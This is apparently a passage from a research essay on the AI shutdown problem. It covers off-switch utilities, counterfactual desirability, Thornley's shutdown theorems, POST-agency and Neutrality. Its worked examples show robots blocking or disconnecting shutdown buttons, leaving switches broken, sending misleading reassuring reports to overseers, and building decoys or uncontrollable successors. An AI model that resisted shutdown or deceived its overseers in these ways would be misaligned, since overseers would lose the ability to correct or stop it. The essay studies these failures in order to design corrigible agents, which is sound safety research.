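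Heitzig and Potham's measure also gives the robot a reason to mention the bearing, since people who don't know about it are less able to prevent damage. The measure works less well when the robot changes what people want. If the robot flatters its overseer until they no longer want to stop it, their measured power may not fall, because they could still stop it if they wanted to. Non-obstruction would count this as a loss only if we judge by the goal the overseer had before switching the robot on, rather than by their new goal.

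Nayebi's assistant may send the cheerful report. With either report, it waits for the overseer, leaves the switch intact and tells the truth, so its first three scores are the same. If neither report has an impact penalty, the choice depends on the task score. Suppose this score is 1 if the robot keeps running and 0 if the overseer stops it, because the designers forgot to include damage to the machine. The cheerful report is then worth 0.9 and the warning 0.4. Nayebi states in the proof that the assistant picks the true message that best serves its task, given how the human will respond. With a correct task score, it would send the warning, but people want an off-switch partly because the task score may be wrong.

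Nayebi recognises that a true message can leave out crucial information. In the workshop version, he relies on the low-impact score to block true but misleading messages that lead to irreversible results. Whether the score blocks them depends on what it measures. One measure he suggests is the highest probability with which anyone could switch the assistant off in the next step. Locking the door to the control room reduces this probability, but a misleading message that reassures the overseer doesn't, because they can still press the button.

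We could instead penalise the assistant in proportion to how much it changes the probability that the overseer actually presses the button. The cheerful report changes this probability by 10 percentage points and the warning by 40, so the warning would receive four times the penalty. The assistant would minimise its penalty by saying nothing about the bearing.

To prefer the warning, the assistant needs some standard for when the overseer *should* press the switch. Carey and Everitt's definition includes one, since it requires the agent to ensure that people ask for a shutdown when they would expect to benefit from it. Nayebi's theorem about human benefit assumes that the overseer already acts this way on the available evidence. A perfectly rational overseer who knew how the assistant chose its reports would learn nothing from a cheerful report, but such a report reassures the overseer in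 this example.

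## Writing options into the description of outcomes

There are many ways to measure the value of an overseer's options, but a short argument suggests that an ordinary utility function can capture any of them. It has three premises:

1. An outcome may record anything the agent cares about.
2. An agent can care about whether its off-switch works, so an outcome may record this.
3. Once the outcomes record it, the agent's choices meet the conditions of expected utility theory.

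If so, the agent chooses as if it maximised a utility function over outcomes. One such function is the earlier one, which adds 2 to output if the switch works. In Case B, it gives 11 to the outcome with a working switch and 10 to the other, and any bonus greater than 1 would lead to the same choice. The function also applies to gambles. Suppose a repair reduces output by half a unit and raises the chance that the switch works from 50% to 90%. The higher chance adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the robot's expected utility, which is more than the 0.5 lost in output, so the robot makes the repair.

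### Which differences count

The first premise is so permissive that any behaviour maximises some utility function. We can construct one by writing the whole history of offers and choices into each outcome, then assigning a utility of 1 to the histories in which the agent chose as it did and 0 to the rest. A robot that disconnects its shutdown switch only on Tuesdays, for example, maximises such a function.

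Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses this "emptiness problem" using John Broome's example of Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences go round in a circle. Maurice explains that staying at home looks cowardly if he has turned down mountaineering, but not if he has turned down Rome. If we treat these as two different outcomes, his ranking is:

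1. staying at home after turning down Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home after turning down mountaineering

The circle has gone, but we could remove any other circle in the same way, so transitivity no longer rules anything out.

Broome suggests two possible limits. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The second allows any distinction, but requires indifference between two outcomes unless the difference between them makes it rational to prefer one. Mamou thinks both limits count against Maurice.

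Whether people could have stopped a machine seems a better reason for a preference than the colour of its switch. However, both of Broome's rules require a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, and many decision theorists want to avoid such judgements. They follow David Hume in accepting any consistent set of preferences. Broome argues that they can't do this, because without such a judgement every set of preferences is consistent under some description. Mamou replies that decision theory assumes that a description captures what matters to the agent. On this view, we need a separate theory of which descriptions are correct.

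Another philosopher, Dreier, proposed asking the agent about further comparisons. Maurice could imagine choosing between mountaineering and an evening at home after turning down Rome. He can never actually face this choice, but if he is really worried about cowardice, he should prefer the evening at home. Mamou objects that a different person, Mauricette, could make the same three choices because she feels homesick in Rome whenever she knows she could have stayed at home. Her reason is as good as Maurice's, but she may still prefer mountaineering to any evening at home, in which case she would fail Dreier's test.

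The robot in Case B is easier to test because it chooses between the two refined outcomes. We can decide in advance to record only its output and whether the switch works. Suppose the robot gives up 1 unit to keep the switch, but refuses to give up half a unit. It then prefers 9 units with the switch to 10 without, and 10 without to 9.5 with. If it also prefers 9.5 units with the switch to 9 with it, its preferences are circular, and no utility function of output and whether the switch works can fit them. So although the emptiness problem means that some description of outcomes will trivially fit any robot, this particular description can fail to fit.

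### Outcomes that nobody could bring about

Refined outcomes cause a technical problem for Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. Savage treats an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. He assumes the agent can rank every such function, including constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state.

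Suppose engineers fitted an off-switch in one state but not in another. A constant act that produced "ran with a working switch" would have to do so even in the state with no switch, which is impossible. Consequences that mention rejected options have the same problem. No act can produce "nine units after turning down ten" in a state where ten was never available.

Savage needs these acts to measure beliefs. To find out which of two states an agent thinks is more likely, we can offer it the same prize for betting on either one. "Ran with a working switch" can't be the prize if one of the states has no switch. But we can use another prize, such as a unit of electricity, so it seems unlikely that the whole theory depends on the impossible acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention two results that support this. Gaifman and Liu needed only two constant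 acts to prove essentially what Savage proved, and Richard Bradley proved something similar by adding structure to the set of prospects. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory avoids the problem here because it starts with known probabilities. We can create an even chance of a working switch by tossing a coin to decide whether to connect it.

### What would have happened

In Case B nobody presses the switch, so the statement that it works is a counterfactual, a claim about circumstances that never arise. The outcome could instead record something more tangible, such as an intact wire, but a robot might leave the wire intact and ignore the signal. A utility function that rewarded the wire would score this robot as highly as one that would stop.

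Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, developed a decision theory in which counterfactuals can themselves have value. They started from Richard Jeffrey's theory, which assigns desirabilities to propositions, such as "the robot makes nine units". A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, so Jeffrey doesn't need Savage's impossible acts. His theory also gives the same answer however finely we divide the possibilities. For example, if a switch can fail because of its wire or its relay, we can list these failures separately or together.

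Jeffrey himself had no account of counterfactuals and expected that nobody would find one. Bradley and Stefánsson's solution is to describe each possibility as a pair of worlds: the actual one and the one that would be actual if some supposition were true. (If there are several suppositions, each has its own world.) For the robot, the supposition is that someone presses the button. When nobody presses it, the desirabilities could be:

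| What actually happens | Robot would stop if someone pressed | Robot would carry on if someone pressed |
|---|---|---|
| It makes 9 units | 11 | 9 |
| It makes 10 units | 12 | 10 |

In Case B, the robot chooses between the outcomes with desirabilities 11 and 10. If it is only 90% sure that a connected switch would work, keeping the switch connected has a desirability of 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 9 = 10.8, which is still better than 10. If the switch is less than 50% likely to work, the robot should disconnect it.

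Bradley and Stefánsson wanted to solve several problems, including one from the economist Peter Diamond. A hospital has one kidney for two patients, Ann and Bob, who have equally strong claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than give the kidney directly to either patient. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", no expected utility function fits this preference, because the value of the coin toss is the average of the two outcomes' values and can't be higher than both.

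In Bradley and Stefánsson's theory, Bob getting the kidney on heads can be better if Ann would have got it on tails than if Bob would have got it either way. What would have happened on tails matters in the same way as what would have happened if someone had pressed the button. They treat Allais's lotteries similarly, since winning nothing can be worse if another choice would have guaranteed a prize. Broome would add fairness to the outcomes in the kidney case and regret to the outcomes of the lotteries. Bradley and Stefánsson think this leaves too much unexplained, including what makes the coin toss fair.

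Stefánsson (2015), in *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, applies the same theory to ethics. In modal consequentialism, the value of what actually happens often depends on what could have happened. His doctoral thesis, *Decision theory and counterfactual evaluation* (2014), contrasts this with non-modal views such as classical utilitarianism, and argues that the most common alternatives to Jeffrey's theory can't be extended to counterfactuals in the same way. A robot that takes 9 units in Case B could be a modal consequentialist that judges its actions only by their results but counts what the overseer could have done as part of the result.

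### What expected utility adds

In Bradley and Stefánsson's framework, an act is a list of conditionals, one for each state. For example, an act might make it true that the robot runs if nobody presses the button and stops if someone does. To calculate expected utility, we multiply the value of what happens in each state by the probability of that state and add up the results. They prove that an agent must meet further conditions for this calculation to represent its preferences. Besides a condition on beliefs, there are two conditions on values:

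- **Separability:** the value of what would happen in one state doesn't depend on what would happen in another. The value of the list is therefore the sum of the values of its entries.
- **Actualism:** if a state isn't the actual one, it makes no difference what would have happened in it.

Actualism and separability are easy to confuse. The economist Paul Samuelson defended a form of separability by arguing that, because a coin can't land both heads and tails, what we would get on tails shouldn't affect how we rank the prizes for heads. Broome similarly asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that these are arguments for actualism, which doesn't imply separability on its own.

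A robot that adds 2 for a working switch violates actualism. In each row of the table above, the same things actually happen, but the two desirabilities differ by 2. The robot doesn't violate separability, however, because the bonus is the same in both rows.

A robot that values its overseer's *choice* violates separability as well. The overseer has a choice only if the robot would do one thing when someone presses the button and another when nobody does. If having a choice is worth 2, the bonuses are:

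| If nobody presses | If someone presses | Bonus for having a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Robot runs | Robot stands idle | 2 |
| Robot runs | Robot runs | 0 |
| Robot stands idle | Robot stands idle | 0 |
| Robot stands idle | Robot runs | 2 |

If separability held, each bonus would be the sum of one number for the entry in the first column and another for the entry in the second. The top and bottom rows together contain the same entries as the two middle rows, so their bonuses would add up to the same total, but the totals are 4 and 0. Including separate values for running and standing idle wouldn't help, because it would add the same amount to both totals.

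Expected utility also restricts what an agent can believe. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, what actually happens must be probabilistically independent of what would have happened otherwise. In their example, a prize is hidden in one of two boxes. If you open one and it's empty, you know you would have won by opening the other, so your beliefs violate the condition. A robot that inspects the wire to find out whether its switch would work violates it too. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rational agents don't have to maximise expected utility.

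A defender could reply that counterfactuals need no value of their own if we describe the actual world fully enough. For example, someone who eats a disappointing dinner at home may regret not going to a restaurant, and that regret is part of the actual world. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that such descriptions don't guarantee separability, because they leave the agent's beliefs unrestricted. The defender's reply is also less convincing for robots than for people, because the robot in Case B may have no feelings about its switch, and its overseer may never think about it. The description would then have to include the fact that the switch works, which is the counterfactual the defender wanted to leave out.

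The robot can still maximise desirability, and doing so constrains its preferences. One condition of Jeffrey's theory is that an uncertain prospect is never better than the best way it could turn out or worse than the worst. A robot violates this condition if it prefers a working switch to a broken one but, for the same output, would rather have a switch that is certainly broken than one that might work. The theory still allows agents to care about any counterfactual, so it doesn't replace Broome's rules about which differences should count.

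### Final states and whole histories

A related debate in AI safety is whether an agent's preferences should cover only how things end up or also what happens along the way. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, contrasts preferences over future states with all other preferences. An agent with preferences only over future states judges a plan by the state of the world after it is finished, usually long after. Byrnes doubts that such an agent can be corrigible. People want to remain in control, which is different from ending up in control, because an AI could take control now and return it much later.

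Suppose a robot's utility is its output plus 2 if the switch works when the day ends. If it leaves the switch connected all day, it makes 9 units and scores 11. If it disconnects the switch in the morning and reconnects it before the day ends, it makes 10 units and scores 12. The robot would therefore disconnect the switch during the hours when someone might need it. We can prevent this by adding the 2 only if the switch works all day, but the utility function then depends on the whole history and not just the final state.

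As an alternative, Byrnes sketches an AI that rates each plan by how well it fits the idea of making many paperclips and how well it fits the idea of humans remaining in control, then combines the two ratings. A plan to make the AI uncontrollable, or to build an uncontrollable successor, would rate poorly on control, so the AI would have a reason to reject it. Byrnes leaves open how the AI would learn these ideas and what it would do in strange situations where they no longer clearly apply.

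The first reader to reply to Byrnes's essay pointed out that earlier corrigibility research had not been limited to future states. In the model of Soares and colleagues, an agent acts, observes whether someone has pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. The utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) depends on the first action, the observation and the second action, so it covers the whole history. Byrnes amended his essay, though he still believed that some leading researchers expected powerful AIs to care only about the distant future. The correction weakens his diagnosis, because Soares and colleagues could use whole histories and still failed to find a function that met all their requirements.

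Another reader objected that the proposal was too abstract, and asked Byrnes to write "the human remains in control" as a utility function for a simple toy environment. A vague definition would be risky because the AI could search for ways of taking control that the definition misses. Soares and colleagues raised the same objection to penalties. They think building a system that runs such a search is already a mistake, even if the search will fail, and compare it to building a toaster that burns bread and then adding a refrigerating element to fix it. Byrnes's AI might avoid this problem because it wants people to stay in control and isn't merely restrained from taking it, but only if its idea of control is close enough to what people mean.

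Whole histories can also leave out whether a switch would have worked. Suppose two robots leave their wires intact and make 9 units each, and nobody presses either button. The first robot would have stopped if someone had pressed its button, while the second would have ignored the signal. The function U can reward both robots for leaving their wires alone, but it can't distinguish between them, because their actions and observations are identical. To distinguish them, the description has to include either the robots' programs or what the robots would have done if someone had pressed their buttons.

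### Exploiting the agent through trades

Byrnes discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a restaurant customer with circular preferences, who pays a cent to swap onion pizza for pineapple, then another to swap pineapple for mushroom, and so on. The customer is wasting his money if he cares only about pizza, but if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, he is buying cheap entertainment. Byrnes also cites Rohin Shah's more general point that any behaviour is consistent with some preferences over whole histories. We therefore can't tell whether a trader has exploited an agent until we have decided what counts as part of an outcome.

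If outcomes record only output and whether the switch works, nobody can exploit the robot in Case B in this way. It accepts a trade only if the trade increases its output plus the bonus. To exploit it, a trader would have to leave it with the same switch setting and less output, which would reduce this total, so the robot would refuse at least one of the trades. The robot gains by giving up 1 unit of output for a connected switch, which it values at 2, although the trade might look foolish to someone who considered only output.

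The robot is still vulnerable to extortion. If someone disconnected its switch five times and charged 1 unit each time to reconnect it, the robot would lose 5 units. Each payment would be reasonable, and the loss would come from the sabotage. A shopkeeper who keeps replacing broken windows also loses money without being irrational.

An agent is less well protected against losing money through a series of trades if its outcomes include what it has turned down. Suppose Maurice has a ticket to Rome and pays a trader a small fee to stay at home instead. The trader then offers him a mountaineering trip. Staying at home would now look cowardly, so he pays to go. Finally, the trader offers him back the ticket to Rome, and he pays for that too. He has paid three fees and has the same ticket he started with.

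This works even though Maurice's refined preferences are transitive, because the offer of mountaineering makes staying at home worse. Each time, he prefers paying to his other option, but he never chose to receive the offers. If he had foreseen them, he could have kept his ticket and refused to trade.

The robot that chooses between the careful and brisk work plans has the same weakness. Suppose it can change plans for a small fee before it starts work. When the cabinet is closed, it pays the fee to change from the brisk plan to the careful one. When the technician opens the cabinet, it pays again to change back. The technician can close and reopen the cabinet indefinitely, collecting two fees each time. If we wrote the state of the cabinet into the outcomes, we could describe every choice as maximising utility, but the robot would still lose the fees. The robot in Case B avoids this problem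 because it values a working switch the same whatever else is on offer, so an offer it declines leaves it no worse off.

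## Shutdown theorems and incomplete preferences

Designers can give a robot extra utility for a working off-switch, but they may forget to, or make the bonus too small. In 2024, Thornley proved three theorems that we can use to find out what the robot would do with the switch in either case. They apply to many agents besides expected-utility maximisers, and the first doesn't require complete preferences.

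### The First Theorem

In this setting, an agent can influence only whether someone presses its shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. Otherwise, it carries on. The agent gives up nothing by interfering, and interfering doesn't affect what happens after a press or without one.

Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 to a robot and shutting down is worth 4.

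| Action | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 |
| Prevent a press | 0.1 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4 |
| Cause a press | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 |

The robot will try to prevent the press. If shutting down were worth 10 and carrying on 4, it would try to cause one. Thornley proves that any agent behaves like this if it has six properties:

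1. **Option Set Independence:** its ranking of two lotteries is the same on every menu. This is the menu-independence condition from earlier.
2. **Backward Induction:** it predicts what it would do or get at the next step after each action, and judges the actions by these predictions.
3. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** it doesn't mind whether it tried to prevent or cause a press, as long as the rest of the trajectory is the same.
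4. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** if it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other.
5. **Transitivity.**
6. **Better Chances:** it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a smaller one.

Such an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers carrying on to shutting down, and will reliably cause the button to be pressed if it prefers shutting down.

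In the proof, the second property lets the agent treat each action as a gamble between shutting down and carrying on. The third and fourth make shutting down equally good whether or not it follows an attempt to prevent shutdown, and the same goes for carrying on. The gambles therefore differ only in their odds, and the sixth property means that the agent prefers the better odds. Transitivity links these comparisons, and menu-independence ensures that they still hold when all three actions are available.

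### Agents that escape the theorem

An agent that prefers carrying on but leaves its shutdown button alone in this situation must lack at least one of the six properties. Some of them are hard to give up. Without Backward Induction, an agent wouldn't connect blocking the button with the work it could do afterwards, but it also couldn't plan that work. Without Better Chances, it could prefer carrying on without caring how likely that was, but it might also not try to make other things it wanted more likely.

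An agent whose preferences aren't transitive might prefer better odds, and be indifferent to whether it got them by tampering, but still not want to tamper. An agent without the fourth property might not mind tampering in any particular trajectory, but dislike gambles between trajectories that include it. Thornley thinks we could perhaps train useful agents with either defect, but finds it hard to see how this would keep them shutdownable. Either defect could appear in preferences that have nothing to do with the button, and not in those that do.

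This leaves menu-independence and indifference to button manipulation. A robot that values its switch can keep menu-independence, but it gives up indifference to button manipulation, because it isn't indifferent between a trajectory in which it left people in control and an otherwise identical one in which it tried to stop them. The same is true of a robot that ranks its overseer's menus, since blocking the button leaves the overseer with a worse menu. Giving up menu-independence is unnecessary and doesn't help much. The robot with the careful and brisk work plans gave it up, and it left its switch alone only until someone offered it a worse way of interfering.

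The bonus of 2 for a working switch was enough in Case B but is too small here. If the robot loses the whole bonus by interfering, leaving the button alone is worth 7 + 2 = 9, while preventing a press is worth 9.4. The bonus must exceed 2.4, which is the difference in value between carrying on and shutting down (6) multiplied by the reduction in the chance of a press (0.4). If carrying on were worth 100, the bonus would have to exceed 38.4.

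Thornley warns that any trained aversion to manipulating the shutdown button might be strong enough in training but later be outweighed by a sufficiently valuable opportunity. The aversion might also be too narrow, as Soares and colleagues warned about penalties. The agent could then still build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or create versions of itself that ignore it.

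### Agents that are useful enough to care

The First Theorem applies only if the agent prefers carrying on or prefers shutting down. Thornley's Second Theorem shows why it is difficult to build an agent that doesn't care either way if its preferences are menu-independent, transitive and complete. If such an agent has no preference between two options, it must be indifferent between them, so any improvement to one, however small, makes the agent prefer that one.

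His example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts before it shuts down, whether its trajectory is short or long. At either length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one, but each short trajectory can tie with at most one long one, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the pairs. An agent that distinguishes well between better and worse results will therefore usually care when it shuts down.

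Interfering with a button takes time and energy, which might discourage an agent from doing it. The Third Theorem is about how much an agent will give up to interfere. It keeps the three conditions above and assumes that we can measure the agent's success at each step with a number. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between trajectories that have the same numbers and end at the same time.

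Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and consider three trajectories:

- A: it discovers nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow, then shuts down.
- B: it discovers 50 facts today and nothing tomorrow, then shuts down.
- C: it discovers 50 facts today, then shuts down.

The agent prefers A to B because it is patient. If it is also indifferent between B and C, because an extra day without discoveries makes no difference to it, it prefers A to C. It will therefore give up 50 facts today to avoid shutting down before tomorrow, and a more patient agent would give up more.

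Rewarding early results more than late ones could make agents less patient. But patience is part of what makes an agent useful, and Thornley proves that even a minimally patient agent will sometimes make a sacrifice to prevent or cause a shutdown. An impatient agent is safe only if interfering always requires a larger sacrifice than it is willing to make.

### Compensating the agent for shutting down

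Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference, described earlier, keeps shutting down and carrying on equally valuable by adjusting one value whenever the other changes. In our example, shutting down is worth 4 and carrying on is worth 10, so we add 6 to the value of shutting down. All three actions are now worth 10 whatever the chance of a press. If preventing a press lowers the value by 0.1, that action is worth 9.9, so the robot leaves the button alone.

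Suppose the wire behind the button has come loose, and mending it would leave the robot with 0.1 less. If the robot mends the wire, it gets 9.9 whether or not someone presses the button. If it doesn't, it gets 10. It therefore won't mend the wire, however small the loss. The compensation removes the motives for both sabotage and repair, because each depends on the robot caring whether the button gets pressed.

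According to Thornley, his theorems don't apply to Armstrong's agents because those agents violate menu-independence. Whether they do depends on how we calculate the compensation. Suppose we match it to the value of the best job the robot could otherwise do. If the only job available is worth 1, shutting down is also worth 1, so the robot is indifferent between them. Adding a second job worth 2 raises the value of shutting down to 2, so the robot now prefers shutting down to the first job. This violates menu-independence, because adding a third option changed how the robot ranks the other two.

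In the version Soares and colleagues discuss, each action has its own compensation. The robot therefore ranks actions by their value if the button is not pressed, and this ranking is menu-independent. The robot escapes the First Theorem because it has no preference between carrying on and shutting down. Its indifference is consistent with the Second Theorem, which allows a few ties. The compensation creates these ties in the cases where the robot might otherwise interfere with its button.

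In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) points out another drawback. Armstrong's agents act as if they were certain never to shut down, so they will make long-term investments that they are very unlikely to complete. For example, such an agent would spend 1 unit today to gain 3 tomorrow, even with a 99% chance that someone will shut it down tonight.

### Agents that someone has asked to stop

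Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof of the First Theorem, but he objects that it describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. He thinks the most important case is an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe and has received a warning. He therefore adds a step to the model in which a human may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

A request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose our robot initially thinks disaster is very unlikely, so it values carrying on at 10. The request raises the robot's estimate of the chance of disaster to 30%, and a disaster is worth −20. Carrying on is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, less than the 4 the robot gets from shutting down. The First Theorem still applies, but it now implies the robot will cause a press. This violates Thornley's rule against causing a press, a rule that Thorstad drops.

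If the agent cares about obeying requests, it is no longer indifferent to button manipulation once someone has asked it to stop, so the theorem doesn't apply. Thorstad argues that the theorem implies a risk of catastrophe only if we also assume that the agent will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. In reply to the point that an aversion to tampering is hard to train, he similarly argues that we need to train it separately only if agents would otherwise cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop.

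Benavoli and colleagues also include the shutdown command in their model. They pair each option with a variable that records whether the robot shuts down, and require that after a shutdown command, blocking it is always worse than some other available action. The command works like an emergency stop, whose utility doesn't depend on the task.

Thorstad's argument shows that the theorem alone doesn't establish how a warned agent will behave. But a robot can disable its button long before anyone has a reason to warn it, and the original numbers apply then, with 9.4 for preventing a press and 7 for leaving the button alone. If the robot disables the button and later ignores a warning, people won't be able to use the button to shut it down. The prospect of useful warnings may still give the robot a reason to leave the button alone in advance, as in the off-switch game.

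We can see this in Case A, where the overseer stops only bad tasks. If the switch is connected, the robot carries on only with good tasks, so carrying on is worth 10. If the switch is disconnected, the robot carries on with every task, so carrying on is worth only 2 on average. Tampering changes the value of carrying on, which the First Theorem's setting excludes. The theorem describes robots that think they would learn nothing about their task from a press.

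### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The Second and Third Theorems both require complete preferences, and Thornley proposes giving up completeness. He wants to train agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). The length of a trajectory is the number of steps before the agent shuts down. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories with the same length, but none between trajectories with different lengths.

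Thornley again defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between X and Y if it sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y. A POST-agent that wants to make paperclips chooses a short trajectory with 3 paperclips over a short one with 1. But it picks at random between a short trajectory with 3 paperclips and a long one with 9, and it still picks at random if the long one has 1,000.

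Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, which would disappear as soon as we improved one of the options. His example is a customer who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No utility function fits these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, while mint with chocolate chips would need more than plain mint. Adding raisins to the mint might make the customer prefer pistachio, but the POST-agent's gap would remain however much we improved or worsened either option.

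POST undermines the theorems at two points. The agent's preferences are incomplete, so the Second and Third Theorems don't apply. It also has no preference between shutting down now and carrying on, which the First Theorem needs as a starting point. The fact that it chooses at random is also convenient for training, because a reward can encourage randomness directly. (Thornley and others have tried this with a reward called DReST, which pays an agent less for repeating the same trajectory-length.)

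### From POST to Neutrality

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between different lengths need not resist shutdown half the time, because choosing whether to resist is never a choice between two definite lengths. Allowing shutdown might give a 99% chance of stopping early and a 1% chance of stopping late, and resisting might reverse these odds. He calls options like these, which give some chance to each length, same-length lotteries. He argues that a competent agent faces no other kind, because an agent that gave some length a probability of exactly zero could never revise it, whatever evidence it saw.

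He needs three more steps to show what a POST-agent does with such options:

1. With three further conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet, POST extends from trajectories to lotteries. The agent then has preferences only between same-length lotteries.
2. An agent that lacks a preference between some prospects won't pay to change their probabilities. Suppose an ice-cream seller spins a wheel to decide which flavour you get, and you have no preference among the flavours. If the seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, you will refuse. This holds whether you are indifferent or have gaps in your preferences.
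3. Shutting down early and shutting down late are prospects between which the POST-agent lacks a preference. It therefore won't pay to change *their* probabilities.

The result, called Neutrality, is that the agent never accepts a worse outcome in order to shift probability between trajectory-lengths. More exactly, if two options make the same set of lengths possible, and one option is at least as good as the other at every such length and better at one or more, the agent always chooses it.

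For example, suppose a robot can leave its button alone or spend 2 units of output to block it:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.10 |
| Block the button | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.50 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the button because blocking has an expected score of 5.50, compared with 5.10 for leaving it alone. A neutral robot compares the two options separately for each shutdown time. Leaving the button alone gives it 3 instead of 1 if it shuts down early, and 9 instead of 7 if it shuts down late, so it leaves the button alone even if blocking would make early shutdown almost impossible.

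Neutrality prevents the agent from resisting shutdown whenever resisting would leave it worse off at one or more lengths and better off at none. (With more than two options, we also have to assume that the agent never chooses one that it ranks below another.) Thornley expects this condition to hold in almost every case, because the agent usually can't use the same resources both to resist shutdown and to pursue its goal.

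Thornley discusses an exception in which the agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. In his example, allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip if the agent is shut down early and 3 if it is shut down late, while seriously resisting gives 0 or 10. The 10 is high because an agent that resisted and survived would conclude that it was powerful enough to make many paperclips. Neither option gives more paperclips in both the early and late cases, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. But surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so a feeble attempt gives 0 or 11. The agent therefore prefers a feeble attempt to a serious one, even though the feeble attempt raises the chance of late shutdown by only 0.0001.

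### Utilities for each length

Neutrality also doesn't settle many ordinary choices. Suppose a robot that makes money for its user can earn $1 today, or invest and earn $3 tomorrow. Earning the dollar is better if the robot shuts down tonight, and investing is better if it doesn't. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition called Neutrality+. The derivation assumes that the agent satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility among lotteries over trajectories of any one length, so each length has its own utility function. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up the expected utilities at all the lengths and chooses the option with the highest total, ignoring how likely each length is. Earning the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the robot invests.

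To add these numbers, we need a common scale for the different lengths. Thornley sets it by training the agent to be indifferent between certain gambles. For example, suppose a coin toss gives a short trajectory on heads and a long one on tails. An extra dollar counts equally at both lengths if, before the toss, the agent is indifferent between adding it to the short trajectory and adding it to the long one.

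An agent with Neutrality+ behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down, although its actual beliefs may be accurate. Its preferences are complete among the options it faces in deployment, so we can assign each option a number, but this number isn't the option's expected utility under the agent's actual beliefs. No single utility function over trajectories fits both these choices and the agent's random choices between options that each guarantee a particular trajectory length.

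### Would a neutral robot mend its switch?

Suppose a neutral robot notices a loose wire that makes its shutdown button unreliable. Mending the wire would lower the robot's score by 0.1 units and raise the chance of early shutdown from 25% to 65%. Depending on when it shuts down, the robot scores 3 or 9 with the wire loose, and 2.9 or 8.9 with the wire mended. The loose wire gives a higher score for either shutdown time, so the robot leaves it loose, regardless of the change in probability. It would make the same choice if mending the wire lowered its score by a thousandth as much. If mending the wire didn't lower its score at all, Neutrality would neither require nor forbid the repair.

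Case B is worse because a neutral robot that cares about output will disconnect the switch to save power. It isn't trying to stay on, but for any given shutdown time it prefers 10 units to 9.

Thornley recognises a similar exception, in which the most convenient site for an agent's paperclip factory happens to be on top of its shutdown button. He calls this accidental resistance and suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. This is a good remedy for the factory case but not for Case B, because if every switch draws power, the robot has the same reason to disconnect each of them.

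A neutral robot therefore doesn't value the shutdown option. It leaves the option alone when interfering uses resources, and gives it up when that saves resources. In Case B it makes the same choice as a robot that cares only about output, though in the 65/35 case it is much safer. Thornley doesn't claim otherwise, since his version of the shutdown problem doesn't include repair.

POST lets designers add such a value, because it allows almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length. If they add 2 to the robot's score at every length when its switch works, mending the wire scores 4.9 or 10.9 and leaving it loose still scores 3 or 9, so the robot mends it. The bonus also makes the robot keep the switch connected in Case B, as before.

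This combination is safer than the bonus alone. An ordinary maximiser weighs the bonus against everything it could gain by staying on, which is why a bonus of 2 was too small in the First Theorem's setting. A neutral robot weighs it only against direct costs and savings, such as the price of a repair. Thornley makes the related point that even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting shutdown helps a neutral agent, because it gives the agent a reason not to resist in more situations. The designers still have to define a working switch.

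### Trades that exploit or close the gaps

Decision theorists often object to incomplete preferences because a trader can exploit them in a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept. Suppose a POST-agent has a short trajectory worth 3. The trader offers to swap it for a long one worth 9, and then to swap that for a short one worth 2. The agent has no preference for or against either swap. If it accepts each offer half the time, it has a 25% chance of ending up with 2 when it could have kept 3.

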